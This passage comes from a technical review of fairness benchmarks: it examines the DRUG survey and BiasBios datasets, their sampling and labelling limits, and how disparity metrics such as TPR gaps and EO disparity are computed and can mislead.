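In Biased MNIST, a tester knows ρ. The corresponding figures for DRUG are the shares of men and women in each class of cannabis use. The repository's documentation gives the totals for gender (942 women and 943 men) and for each class, but not the number of men and women in each class. A reader can easily count these from the two gender codes in the numerical file or from the categories in *Drug consumption database* (Fehrman, Egan and Mirkes, 2019), which contains the original answers. Any paper that reports gender disparity on DRUG should include these 12 counts, because without them a reader cannot tell how much a classifier could benefit from using gender.

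Suppose, using invented figures, that men make up 60% of the people who used cannabis in the last day and 40% of those who never did. A classifier trained on such data would gain accuracy by predicting "last day" more often for men and "never used" more often for women. It would recognise recent use more often in men than in women with otherwise identical answers. As in BiasBios, the main objection would be that the classifier treats men and women unequally.

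Park, Kim and Whang use all 12 inputs, so their classifier receives gender directly. In *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on the same survey with and without ethnicity, their sensitive attribute, as an input. Adding ethnicity raised the accuracy of a linear model from 79% to 81%, but it also raised the true positive rate gap from 0.25 to 0.44. For a nonlinear model, accuracy rose from 81% to 82% and the gap from 0.22 to 0.45. The result may not carry over to gender, but anyone running DRUG can check by training once with the gender column and once without it.

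Removing the gender column would probably not hide gender completely, because the collectors' coding of it shows that men and women differ in their other answers. Gender has only two categories, so the line in the third step runs straight from the average man to the average woman on the components of age, education and the psychological scores. The distance between these averages is the difference between the two gender codes, 0.96, unless the collectors rescaled the codes. Most of those inputs have a standard deviation close to 1, and with more than 900 people of each gender, chance would not produce a distance this large. A classifier could therefore partly infer gender from the remaining inputs, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues still found traces of gender in scrubbed biographies with a neural network.

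### Other tasks made from the same survey

The survey covers 18 drugs, with seven possible answers for each, and includes several possible sensitive attributes, so it can supply many tasks. Fehrman and colleagues alone define drug users in four ways, as people who have used a drug in the last decade, year, month or week. The share of respondents who count as cannabis users falls from 67% under the decade definition to 34% under the week definition.

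Putzel and Lee's *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) reduces the seven cannabis answers to three. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) uses four classes, following a later version of *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* by Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021). Denis and colleagues also developed ε-fair, the correction that Park, Kim and Whang add to several methods. The R package fairml includes a copy of the data, and the example on its RDocumentation help page, *drug.consumption*, predicts a column named "Meth". According to the repository's documentation, this means methadone, although readers could easily mistake it for methamphetamine.

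| Work | Drug | Classes, with respondents | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, Kim and Whang | cannabis | six levels of recency | gender |
| Putzel and Lee | cannabis | never (413), before the past year (473), in the past year (999) | two groups, not named |
| *Set to Be Fair* | cannabis | never (413), before the past year (473), in the past year but not the past day (536), in the past day (463) | college degree |
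| Donini and colleagues | heroin, as described | never (1,605), ever (280) | ethnicity: white or other |
| RDocumentation | methadone | recency of use | age, gender and race |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even when the drug is the same. Putzel and Lee's uncorrected classifier is 74% accurate, compared with 44.2% for Park, Kim and Whang's plain training, but always predicting the largest of Putzel and Lee's three classes would score 53%. Their work also suggests that the sample is small for some purposes, because a correction that removed all disparity on the data used to fit it raised disparity from 0.07 to 0.16 on other respondents.

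The task that Donini and colleagues describe as "problem number 16 (concerning heroin)" may not concern heroin. Heroin is eleventh in the repository's list of drugs, and the sixteenth is magic mushrooms. The reported accuracies also suggest a different drug. Since 1,605 of the 1,885 respondents had never used heroin, always predicting "never used" would be 85% accurate, yet the ordinary support vector machines scored between 79% and 82%, even when tuned purely for accuracy. For magic mushrooms, always predicting the more common answer would be 52% accurate, which makes results around 80% much more plausible. If the count starts from zero, as in many programming languages, number 16 is nicotine, for which the equivalent figure is 77%. Donini and colleagues have published their code, which should show which drug the task concerns. Until someone checks it, quoting these results as evidence about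 heroin would be unwise.

They also chose their datasets partly by disparity, keeping only those on which a support vector machine had a true positive rate gap above 0.1. This is reasonable for testing a method that reduces disparity, since there has to be some to reduce. But because DRUG needed a large gap to be included in their comparison, its gap is weak evidence of how common such disparities are.

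### What the sample can support

Gender is a suitable sensitive attribute because the sample contains almost exactly as many women as men. Ethnicity is much less suitable because 1,720 of the 1,885 respondents are white, while 33 are Black, 26 are Asian and 106 gave a mixed or other background. Fehrman and colleagues write that the small number of people in specific non-white categories "precludes any analyses involving racial categories".

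Donini and colleagues deal with the small numbers by combining everyone who is not white into one group of 165. This makes the calculation possible, but the group has little meaning, since a classifier could work well for Asian respondents and badly for Black ones without the combined figure showing it. The group is also still small for some tasks. If the task really was heroin, and use was equally common in both groups, only about 25 of the 165 would ever have used it, and the true positive rate for users would be calculated from even fewer people in any test set. For magic mushrooms, the number of users would be about 79. Results by ethnicity on this survey can show that an algorithm does what its designers intended, but they are very weak evidence about how it would treat any particular ethnic group.

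The sample's collectors point out that it also contains a far higher proportion of drug users than the general population. More than half of the respondents had used cannabis in the previous year, and a quarter in the previous day. Respondents average 59.6 for neuroticism and 43.9 for conscientiousness, on a scale where the population average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Drug users differ from the rest of the sample in the same directions. The respondents are also highly educated, with 45% holding a university degree. A classifier trained on this sample would probably overestimate drug use among ordinary adults, and the gender differences in it may not match those elsewhere.

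Snowball sampling may also make the test somewhat easier than predicting drug use among strangers. Friends often resemble one another and may use drugs together, and a random split can put one friend in the training set and another in the test set. The file does not record who invited whom, so a researcher cannot keep friends on the same side of the split.

All the labels are self-reported, and there is no independent measurement, such as a drug test, to check them against. Anonymity gives people less reason to lie, and the Semeron question suggests that few respondents invented drug use, but the question cannot detect people who concealed it. If men and women differ in how willing they are to admit recent use, some labels will be wrong more often for one gender, and disparity scores will be calculated as if those labels were correct.

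The answers are now about 15 years old, though they can look more recent because the repository copy dates from 2016 and *Personality Traits and Drug Consumption* (Fehrman, Egan and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same 1,885 people. About a third of the respondents lived in Canada or the United States, and since the survey closed, Canada and many US states have legalised recreational cannabis. The age of the data matters little when researchers compare two methods on the same table, but it makes DRUG a poor guide to who uses cannabis today.

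## How BiasBios is built

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected BiasBios from the web automatically, which gave them about 200 times as many records as DRUG. A program inferred each person's occupation and gender from the wording of their biography rather than from self-reports, so its rules can produce wrong labels.

### From web pages to labelled biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used sixteen of its snapshots from 2014 to 2018. They worked in four steps:

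1. They looked for English lines that open with two capitalised words, as a name would, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the official US list of occupations. Another word may come before the title, as in "is a registered nurse".
2. In a small part of the archive, they found the 28 most frequent occupations. They merged some titles, so an economics professor counts simply as a professor.
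3. They extracted the biographies for those 28 occupations from all sixteen snapshots.
4. They removed duplicates, which they defined as biographies with the same first name, last name and occupation and no conflict between the middle names.

This left 397,340 biographies. Professor is the most common occupation, with 118,400 biographies, and rapper is the least common, with 1,406. The biographies range from 18 to 194 tokens (words and punctuation marks), with a median of 72.

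The first sentence of each biography supplies the occupation label, and the classifier receives only the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented biography whose first sentence introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse. The remaining text mentions her degree from Lehigh University and her experience with weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes, and the correct prediction is "nurse". Gender is assigned from the pronouns, so "She" in the second sentence labels the biography as a woman's.

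De-Arteaga and colleagues put 65% of the biographies in the training set (258,370), 10% in the validation set (39,635) and 25% in the test set (99,335). They kept the mix of occupations the same in all three. About 30% of the biographies are of professors, so a classifier that always predicts "professor" would be right about 30% of the time.

The table shows how unevenly women and men are spread across some of the occupations. The counts come from *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019), but with the two gender columns swapped.

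| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,696 | 289 | 92.7% |
| Nurse | 17,263 | 1,738 | 90.9% |
| Yoga teacher | 1,408 | 259 | 84.5% |
| Teacher | 9,813 | 6,460 | 60.3% |
| Physician | 20,298 | 20,805 | 49.4% |
| Professor | 53,438 | 65,049 | 45.1% |
| Attorney | 12,531 | 20,182 | 38.3% |
| Software engineer | 1,096 | 5,837 | 15.8% |
| Surgeon | 2,023 | 11,637 | 14.8% |
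| Rapper | 136 | 1,274 | 9.6% |

Prost and colleagues print these counts under the opposite headings, which would make 91% of nurses men and 85% of surgeons women. The headings are almost certainly reversed. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that women are 14.6% of the surgeons in their test set, close to the 14.8% in the table above. Prost and colleagues' "female" column also holds 53.9% of all the biographies, which is exactly the share of men in a copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Using the printed headings to correlate the share of women with the true positive rate (TPR) gap would reverse the sign of the result, for example from 0.85 to −0.85.

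### A correlation that nobody chose

The correlation between gender and occupation in BiasBios comes from who does each job and who has an online biography. It is nearly absent for physicians and very strong for dietitians. BiasBios has no parameter like ρ in Biased MNIST for varying the strength of the correlation, so a tester cannot easily tell how much of a disparity comes from the correlation and how much from other differences between the biographies.

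Researchers can change the correlation only by changing which biographies they use. For one experiment, De-Arteaga and colleagues drew a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The undated model card *roberta bios biased*, by the Hugging Face user Fannyjrd, describes a version of the dataset modified to strengthen the correlation. A language model trained on that version was 87.8% accurate on a test set modified in the same way and 85.4% accurate on the original test set.

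The correlation also means that a classifier's answers would reveal something about gender even if it named every occupation correctly and made no use of gender. Jourdan (2024) points out in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* that occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. In the full set of counts from Prost and colleagues, guessing the more common gender in each occupation would be right for 62.7% of people, compared with 53.9% for always guessing "man".

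### What scrubbing removes and what remains

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier. The simplest uses a bag of words, which records the words that occur in the biography but not their order. Another averages word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. The third is a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order and gives each an attention weight that sets how much it contributes to the prediction.

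Each classifier was trained once on the full text and once on scrubbed text. Scrubbing deleted the person's first name and eleven words: he, him, his, himself, she, her, hers, herself, Mr, Mrs and Ms. In Nancy Lee's biography, it deleted only "She" and "Nancy". Other gendered words, such as "mother", "husband" and "women", were left in.

"Bias in Bios" computes the gap in true positive rate between women and men for each occupation and correlates it with the share of women in that occupation. In a separate test of the classifiers trained on full text, it removes first names from the test biographies, swaps the other gender words for their opposites and counts how many predictions change.

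| Classifier | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) reports similar correlations on full text, between 0.88 and 0.90 for three classifiers on the researchers' own copy of the dataset before any debiasing.

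The correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the share of women, not how large they are, so its modest fall after scrubbing does not show how much the gaps shrank. Halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the gaps shrank, although some remained very large, and that accuracy stayed roughly the same. In a similar experiment with a longer list of deleted words, Prost and colleagues found that scrubbing reduced the average gap from 9.1 to 7.0 percentage points and accuracy from 81.8% to 80.4%.

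The swap test shows more directly that the classifiers use gender words, since the rest of the biography stays the same. Among the biographies that the bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% of the female rappers as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys. The percentages in the table are probably a little too high as estimates of the effect of gender words, because the altered biographies also lack first names. Removing only the names would show how much this matters.

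De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much information about gender survives scrubbing by training classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. They used the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender and sampled 1,000 per gender from each occupation, so that occupation did not predict gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

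Prost and colleagues also report 68% for predicting gender after scrubbing, but they predicted it from the internal representation of an occupation classifier and did not balance the occupations. Occupation alone gives about 63% on the full dataset, so their result is only about five points above what a perfect occupation classifier would reveal. The result from De-Arteaga and colleagues is 18 points above chance and is much better evidence that men and women in the same occupation have different biographies.

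### Why other words signal gender

De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted how strongly each word in the vocabulary correlates with gender and concluded that deleting every correlated word would not be feasible. In their network for predicting gender, the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently received the most attention. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) describe less obvious clues, such as the mention of a women's college or a fraternity, which almost always reveals a person's gender even without pronouns. They also cite research showing that men and women with similar experience write different résumés, that letters of recommendation describe women as more communal, and that Wikipedia articles about notable women give more space to family and romantic life.

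A classifier can learn to use these clues once the pronouns are gone. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how much attention their occupation network gave to the word "women" with and without scrubbing, and it was higher after scrubbing in every occupation. Part of the rise is automatic, because the attention weights in each biography add up to 1, so deleting some words leaves more weight for the others. A comparison with words unrelated to gender would show how much.

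They also gave unscrubbed biographies to the network trained on scrubbed ones. Although "she" never appeared in the training biographies, this network gave the word a lot of attention, more than the network trained on full text did. They attribute this to its word embeddings, which came from a large body of other text where "she" appears in similar contexts to words like "woman". Anyone who deploys a classifier trained on scrubbed text therefore needs to scrub its input biographies too.

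These clues can also disadvantage some women relative to other women, which a TPR gap does not measure. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a biography uses "she" from the rest of its text, and used its output to score how typically feminine the writing is. Among the women in each occupation, they correlated this score with the probability that an occupation classifier gave to the correct occupation. In occupations dominated by men, classifiers tended to give the correct occupation a higher probability when a woman's biography resembled those of men. Classifiers adjusted to reduce the gap between the sexes often still did this.

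### How a gap compounds an imbalance

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove a short theorem about what happens when a classifier recognises the rarer gender less often. Let π be the share of women in an occupation, and let TPR_w and TPR_m be the shares of its women and men that the classifier recognises. Among the people it correctly recognises, the share of women is

π × TPR_w / (π × TPR_w + (1 − π) × TPR_m)

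If π is below 0.5 and TPR_w is below TPR_m, this share is smaller than π. The ratio of women to men makes the reason clearer:

women/men among those recognised = women/men in the occupation × TPR_w/TPR_m

Suppose there are 2,000 surgeons, of whom 300 (15%) are women, and a classifier recognises 60% of the women and 75% of the men as surgeons. It finds 180 women and 1,275 men, so women make up 12.4% of the surgeons it finds. The ratio of women to men is a fifth lower in this group than among all 2,000 surgeons, because 0.6/0.75 is 0.8.

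The share would fall for any value of π, as long as the classifier recognises women less often than men. The condition that π is below 0.5 only ensures that the fall worsens an existing imbalance. The theorem itself is simple arithmetic, and the interesting part is the empirical finding that classifiers in BiasBios tend to recognise women less often in occupations where women are already scarce, and men less often where men are scarce.

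The theorem covers only people the classifier labels correctly. A recruiter's list of surgeons would also include people wrongly labelled as surgeons, and if many of them were women, the list might be less male than the theorem implies.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated use, in which only the people correctly recognised in one round remain candidates in the next. They estimated from their data how the gap changes with the share of women, and the imbalances grew over ten rounds. Even with the fixed rates in the example above, women's share would fall from 15% to 1.9% after ten rounds. The simulation shows the direction of the effect but is not a forecast, because it has no new entrants and assumes that people find work only through the classifier.

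Whether compounding an imbalance is unjust depends partly on what caused the imbalance. De-Arteaga and colleagues rely on the principle that people have a duty not to worsen the effects of an earlier injustice. This principle applies to surgeons if discrimination helped keep women out of surgery, but it applies less strongly to an imbalance that arose from free choices.

### Gendered words that may be relevant to the job

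Some gendered words are informative about a person's work, which is one objection to treating them all as sources of bias. A physician who specialises in women's health will probably use the word "women", and a classifier that ignored it would lose evidence about her occupation. Jourdan makes a related distinction between cues that bear on the task, such as experience in a similar role, and cues that merely correlate with the answer, such as gender.

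The extra attention to "women" after scrubbing is some evidence that the word's relevance to the job does not fully explain its use. Deleting the pronouns around a word makes it more useful as a substitute for them but no more relevant to the job. Relevance also does little to justify the use of "husband" or "mother", which have no obvious connection with most of the 28 occupations.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Cheng and colleagues assume that a fair classifier should show no association with gender norms, because career prospects should not depend on gender. They would therefore consider even an informative word a problem if it makes women harder to find. Someone who only wants a classifier to label occupations accurately would keep the word. Measuring the TPR gap cannot resolve this disagreement, because the gap is the same size whatever caused it.

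Testers can at least separate gendered language that is relevant to the occupation from language that is not, using a version of Cheng and colleagues' measure that scores feminine writing only on the irrelevant language. If a classifier's predictions still correlate with that score, relevance to the occupation cannot be the reason. The *medical-bios* subset contains 10,000 of the biographies, covering psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. For 100 of them, human annotators marked the words that explain why the person has that occupation. Testers can use these annotations to check whether a classifier relies on the same words as people do, but 100 biographies are too few for precise estimates for each occupation and gender.

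### Errors in the labels and limits of the sample

De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report checking any of the labels by hand, and their procedure allows several kinds of error. The pattern allows other words before the job title, so it could match someone who "is a former teacher". A person with two jobs gets only one label, even if most of the biography is about the other job. The check for duplicates requires the same occupation, so a woman introduced as a poet on one web page and as a professor on another appears twice with different labels. If the rest of the text is the same, no classifier can get both copies right, and one copy may be in the training set while the other is in the test set. Two professors who share a name may also count as one person.

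The rate of these errors is unknown. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen biographies would give a rough estimate. It would also be worth comparing the error rates for women and men, because a difference would distort the TPR gaps.

The gender labels are binary, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Cheng and colleagues searched for biographies with nonbinary pronouns, and professor was the only occupation with more than 20, so measuring recognition rates reliably for this group would require another data source. Pronouns can also give the wrong label when a biography mentions someone else, such as a spouse. If the person wrote the biography, the label is probably the gender they identify with, but De-Arteaga and colleagues cannot be sure that they did. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) describes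 the labels as perceived gender, which is the safer term.

The biographies in BiasBios come from Common Crawl, but some papers give the source as LinkedIn. *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers* (Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues, 2023) refers to over 400,000 LinkedIn biographies. The abstract of Jourdan's thesis also mentions LinkedIn, though the thesis later gives the correct source. The mistake matters because LinkedIn users write their own profiles, mostly for employers, whereas the biographies in BiasBios may come from any kind of website and may have been written by someone else.

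People with online biographies also differ from the workforce as a whole. Three in ten people in the dataset are professors, a higher share than in any country. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems right for their main finding, because it concerns how gaps relate to imbalances within the dataset. But the size of a gap in BiasBios is not a reliable estimate of how a recruitment tool would affect real applicants.

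BiasBios is large, but some of its groups are small. The test set, a quarter of the data, has about 34 female rappers and 65 male yoga teachers. Misclassifying one more female rapper lowers that group's recognition rate by about three percentage points, compared with less than a hundredth of a point for one more male professor.

### Why copies differ in size

The original release contains code but no biographies. According to the instructions from Microsoft, which employed several of the dataset's creators, the code downloads the sixteen snapshots and extracts the biographies again. This takes about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores. Each record contains the full biography, a scrubbed version, the occupation, the gender and the length of the first sentence. Users of the full version have to remove the first sentence, because it states the occupation that the classifier is meant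 to predict.

Researchers who rebuilt the dataset ended up with different numbers of biographies.

| Copy | Biographies | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 397,340 | 258,370 | 39,635 | 99,335 |
| Prost and colleagues | 397,907 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Hugging Face | 396,189 | 257,478 | 39,642 | 99,069 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 393,423 | 255,710 | 39,369 | 98,344 |
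| Park, Kim and Whang | about 350,000 | 253,000 | not stated | 97,000 |

The sources give inconsistent counts. Prost and colleagues give the total as 397,340 in their text, but the counts in their table add up to 567 more. Ravfogel and colleagues say that 5,557 biographies were no longer on the web, and give the original size as 399,000 instead of 397,340. The Hugging Face page describes its copy as the version from Ravfogel and colleagues, but that copy has 2,766 more biographies than they report.

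A 1% difference in size should hardly affect a score, but combining copies is riskier. If two research teams split the data independently, about 65% of the biographies in one team's test set will be in the other team's training set. A classifier trained on one copy and tested on the other could then score well partly because its training data included most of the test biographies. Researchers should therefore take all three parts from the same copy and name that copy in their paper.

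The Hugging Face copy is the easiest to obtain and is still in use. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), for example, uses the copy's 257,478 training biographies to find how an image generator represents gender in each profession. The copy provides only the text labelled "hard text", which includes names and pronouns. Anyone who wants scrubbed biographies has to produce them, and should publish the list of deleted words because the lists differ between papers. Jourdan also removes email addresses and web links as part of general cleaning, which may matter for scrubbing too, because an email address often contains a first name.

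### The version that Park, Kim and Whang use

Park, Kim and Whang keep the 25 most frequent occupations. By the counts from Prost and colleagues, this drops interior designers, personal trainers and rappers, who together make up about 1% of the biographies. Removing 1% from the copy that Ravfogel and colleagues describe leaves about 253,000 training and 97,000 test biographies, the numbers that Park, Kim and Whang report. Park, Kim and Whang most likely used this copy and left its validation set out of their total, since the larger copies do not match their numbers.

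Dropping rappers removes the smallest group, but several others are nearly as small. The whole dataset has 211 biographies of female DJs and 259 of male yoga teachers.

The stages introduce the occupations from largest to smallest, so the early stages contain far more data than the later ones. If the order follows the shares in the Hugging Face copy, the first stage consists of professors, physicians, attorneys, photographers and journalists, who account for 60% of the data. The last stage consists of chiropractors, pastors, paralegals, yoga teachers and DJs, who account for less than 3%, or about 6,500 training biographies.

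This order also puts some easily confused occupations in different stages. The model learns to recognise attorneys in the first stage and paralegals, most of whom are women, in the last. Since learning new classes tends to make a model forget similar old ones most, learning paralegals might make it forget female attorneys faster than male ones. Reporting the recognition rates for female and male attorneys after each stage would show whether this happens. The replay buffer does little to prevent forgetting in large groups, since its 32 examples per group are less than 0.1% of the roughly 42,000 male professors in the training set.

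### Other languages and derived versions

*Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) adds versions in Spanish, French and German, built by the same procedure using both masculine and feminine job titles. A Spanish biography can introduce a doctor as "doctor" or "doctora", and many other words in these languages change with gender. Deleting names and pronouns therefore removes less of the evidence about gender than it does in English.

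The Spanish and French versions are also smaller. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) lists 72,269 Spanish biographies in 72 professions and 65,851 French ones in 27, compared with 393,423 English ones in 28. According to *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, the French and Spanish data are especially unbalanced between women and men, and its experiments exclude professions with fewer than 500 biographies to reduce noise. A larger gap in Spanish than in English might therefore come from differences in the number of professions, group sizes or grammar, so it is not in itself evidence that a model is more biased in Spanish.

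*Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2021) produces biographies in three Indian languages by translating English ones with Google Translate. It keeps only occupations with a fairly even balance of women and men, which removes most of the imbalance that BiasBios is normally used to test. Google Translate may be partly responsible for any disparity in the translated data.

Some derived versions change the text or the groups. *TaCo* (2023) introduces Bios-neutral, a copy without explicit gender indicators. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov et al., 2019) measures gaps by race as well as gender, on both original and scrubbed biographies. *BIOS dataset* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2024) divides people into four groups by gender and wealth. Microsoft's code doesn't record race or wealth, so anyone who uses these groups should first find out how the researchers assigned people to them.

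## Computing the disparity scores

All the scores below can be computed from a classifier's predictions on a test set, split by class and group. They summarise the predictions in different ways, so a classifier can look fair by one score and unfair by another. Suppose a test set has 200 surgeons and 200 nurses, and a classifier labels each person as one or the other.

| Group | People | Correctly labelled | Accuracy |
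|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Male surgeons | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Female nurses | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Male nurses | 40 | 34 | 85% |

Overall accuracy is 350 out of 400, or 87.5%. In the formulas, a(y, g) is the accuracy on members of class y whose sensitive attribute has value g. K is the number of classes and G is the number of values of the sensitive attribute. Both are 2 here.

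### The formulas

Unbiased accuracy is the plain average over the groups:

unbiased accuracy = (1/KG) × Σ a(y, g)

Unbiased accuracy here is 80%. It estimates how accurate the classifier would be if gender had nothing to do with occupation. It is lower than the overall accuracy of 87.5% because the two groups with the lowest accuracy are also the smallest. The two measures are equal when all groups are the same size. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues built such a test set from a version of MNIST with red or blue backgrounds, labelled odd or even. Half of each class in the test set had each colour, however skewed the training set was.

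Worst-group accuracy is the smallest a(y, g), which is 50% here. It does not show how much better the classifier does on the other groups.

The TPR gap compares two groups within one class:

gap(y) = a(y, women) − a(y, men)

The gap is −40 percentage points for surgeons and +10 for nurses. The sign shows which gender the classifier recognises less often. De-Arteaga and colleagues needed this to relate the gaps to the share of women in each occupation.

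BiasBios has 28 such gaps, which makes classifiers hard to compare. *What's in a Name?* therefore combines them into a root mean square (RMS):

RMS gap = √((1/K) × Σ gap(y)²)

In the example, the RMS gap is √((40² + 10²)/2), or 29.2 points. A plain average would be −15, because the gaps partly cancel. Squaring prevents that and gives large gaps more weight, which is why it was chosen. On unscrubbed biographies, a simple network had an RMS gap of 0.173 and a largest gap of 0.511. That one gap, out of 28, accounts for almost a third of the mean square, so closing the gap for a single occupation could noticeably improve the score.

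EO disparity, as Park, Kim and Whang define it, compares each group with its whole class:

EO disparity = (1/KG) × Σ |a(y, g) − a(y)|

where a(y) is the accuracy on everyone in class y. That is 82% for surgeons, so the two distances are 32 and 8 points. For nurses it is 93%, and the distances are 2 and 8. The average is 12.5 points, or 0.125. EO disparity measures how much a person's chance of being labelled correctly depends on their gender once their occupation is known. With more than two classes it is weaker than the usual definition of equalized odds, because it ignores which wrong label people receive.

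DP disparity ignores the true occupation:

DP disparity = (1/KG) × Σ |p(y | g) − p(y)|

where p(y | g) is the share of group g that the classifier assigns to class y, rightly or wrongly, and p(y) is the share of everyone. In the example, the classifier labels 28 of the 200 women as surgeons (20 surgeons and 8 nurses), or 14%. It does the same for 150 of the 200 men, or 75%. The overall share is 44.5%, so each distance is 30.5 points. The distances for nurses are the same, and the DP disparity is 0.305. It measures whether women and men receive each label equally often.

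Park, Kim and Whang also use equal-error-rate (EER) disparity, which compares classes instead of groups. It is the average absolute difference between each class's accuracy and overall accuracy. The EER disparity here is 0.055.

The next table gives the scores for this classifier, a perfect one, and one that labels everybody a surgeon.

| Score | Example classifier | Perfect classifier | Always "surgeon" |
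|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 87.5% | 100% | 50% |
| Unbiased accuracy | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| RMS gap | 0.292 | 0 | 0 |
| EO disparity | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| DP disparity | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0 |
| EER disparity | 0.055 | 0 | 0.500 |

The RMS gap and EO disparity do not distinguish the perfect classifier from the useless one. DP disparity ranks the useless classifier first and gives the other two nearly the same score.

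### EO disparity is half the average gap

When the sensitive attribute has two values, EO disparity is exactly half the mean absolute TPR gap. To see why, take one class and let w be the share of its members who are women. The class accuracy is then a weighted average of the two group accuracies:

a(y) = w × a(y, women) + (1 − w) × a(y, men)

Subtracting this from each group's accuracy gives the two distances:

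|a(y, women) − a(y)| = (1 − w) × |gap(y)|

|a(y, men) − a(y)| = w × |gap(y)|

They add up to |gap(y)| whatever w is, so their average is half of it. Averaging over classes gives

EO disparity = ½ × mean of |gap(y)|

In the example, the absolute gaps of 40 and 10 points have a mean of 25, and the EO disparity is half of that, 12.5. The same argument applies to DP disparity, with shares of predictions in place of accuracies. It does not extend to three or more groups, because the average distance is then not a fixed fraction of any one gap.

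By this rule, the gaps are twice as large as the published scores. On Biased MNIST, Park, Kim and Whang report an EO disparity of 0.365 for iCaRL, an established method that replays stored examples. This means an average gap of 73 points between digits on their assigned colour and digits on other colours. On BiasBios, they report 0.072 for FSW, or a gap of about 14 points between women and men.

The 73-point gap has the same problem as their score for plain training. If half of each digit's test images have the assigned colour, a gap that large would put the better group's accuracy above 100%. EO disparity on such a test set cannot exceed the error rate, which was 19.8% for iCaRL.

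Seven of the nine methods exceed this limit. Halving their scores brings all seven within it, which is consistent with the code having recorded the full gap. iCaRL's average gap would then be 36.5 points, with accuracies of about 98% and 62% in the two groups. This is more plausible than the 73 points that the stated formula implies.

### How a useless classifier can look fair

Park, Kim and Whang report the lowest EO disparity on Biased MNIST, 0.016, for fine-tuning, a baseline that trains only on each stage's new digits. Plain training on all ten digits at once scored 0.108, and FSW scored 0.119.

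Fine-tuning's accuracy was 0.449. Their accuracy and disparity scores are averages over the five stages, each computed on the digits introduced so far. A model that recognises the newest two digits perfectly and nothing else would get everything right after the first stage, half after the second, a third after the third, and so on:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.457

Fine-tuning therefore produced almost exactly such a model. It classified none of the forgotten digits correctly, whether on their assigned colour or another, so the gap for those digits is zero. After the last stage, eight of the ten digits have a zero gap, which lowers the average.

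Ranking by disparity alone can put a method that has barely learned the task in first place. Park, Kim and Whang partly address this by leaving fine-tuning out when they mark the best scores. But among the methods they do rank, FaIRL has the lowest EO disparity on all three benchmarks and is less accurate than fine-tuning on all three. On BiasBios, for example, its accuracy was 0.400 and fine-tuning's was 0.420. They acknowledge that they could not tune FaIRL thoroughly, so the result is weak evidence of what the method can do.

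In the original experiments with FaIRL, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found the same effect in a method called LwF. After the last stage on BiasBios, LwF had a smaller RMS gap than iCaRL (0.045 versus 0.095) but was much less accurate (17.9% versus 97.7%). They point out that LwF scored well on fairness because most of its predictions were wrong.

They offer a similar explanation for why iCaRL beats FaIRL on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.95, where iCaRL's RMS gap is 0.170 and FaIRL's is at least 0.237. The explanation is less convincing here because neither method's accuracy had collapsed. iCaRL averaged 69.9% and the best version of FaIRL reached 75.7%. Lower accuracy reduces a gap only if the extra errors fall mainly on the group that was doing better, and checking this would require each group's accuracy.

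EER disparity reveals forgetting. If a model recognises a share s of the classes perfectly and none of the others, its EER disparity is 2s(1 − s). For the five stages this gives 0, 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and 0.32, which average 0.328. Park, Kim and Whang report 0.326 for fine-tuning on ordinary MNIST. Worst-group accuracy would also reveal forgetting, since it is zero as soon as the model forgets one class completely.

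A classifier can also look fair because the tester split the examples by the wrong attribute. In one experiment, Reddy and colleagues added a small box to each image, placed on the left for 90% of even digits and 10% of odd ones. Background colour had no relation to the label. Accuracy fell consistently, but they saw no clear trend in fairness when they measured it by colour. Most methods scored worse when they measured fairness by the position of the box. The disparity scores for BiasBios and DRUG cover only gender, so a low score is not evidence that a classifier is fair across race or age.

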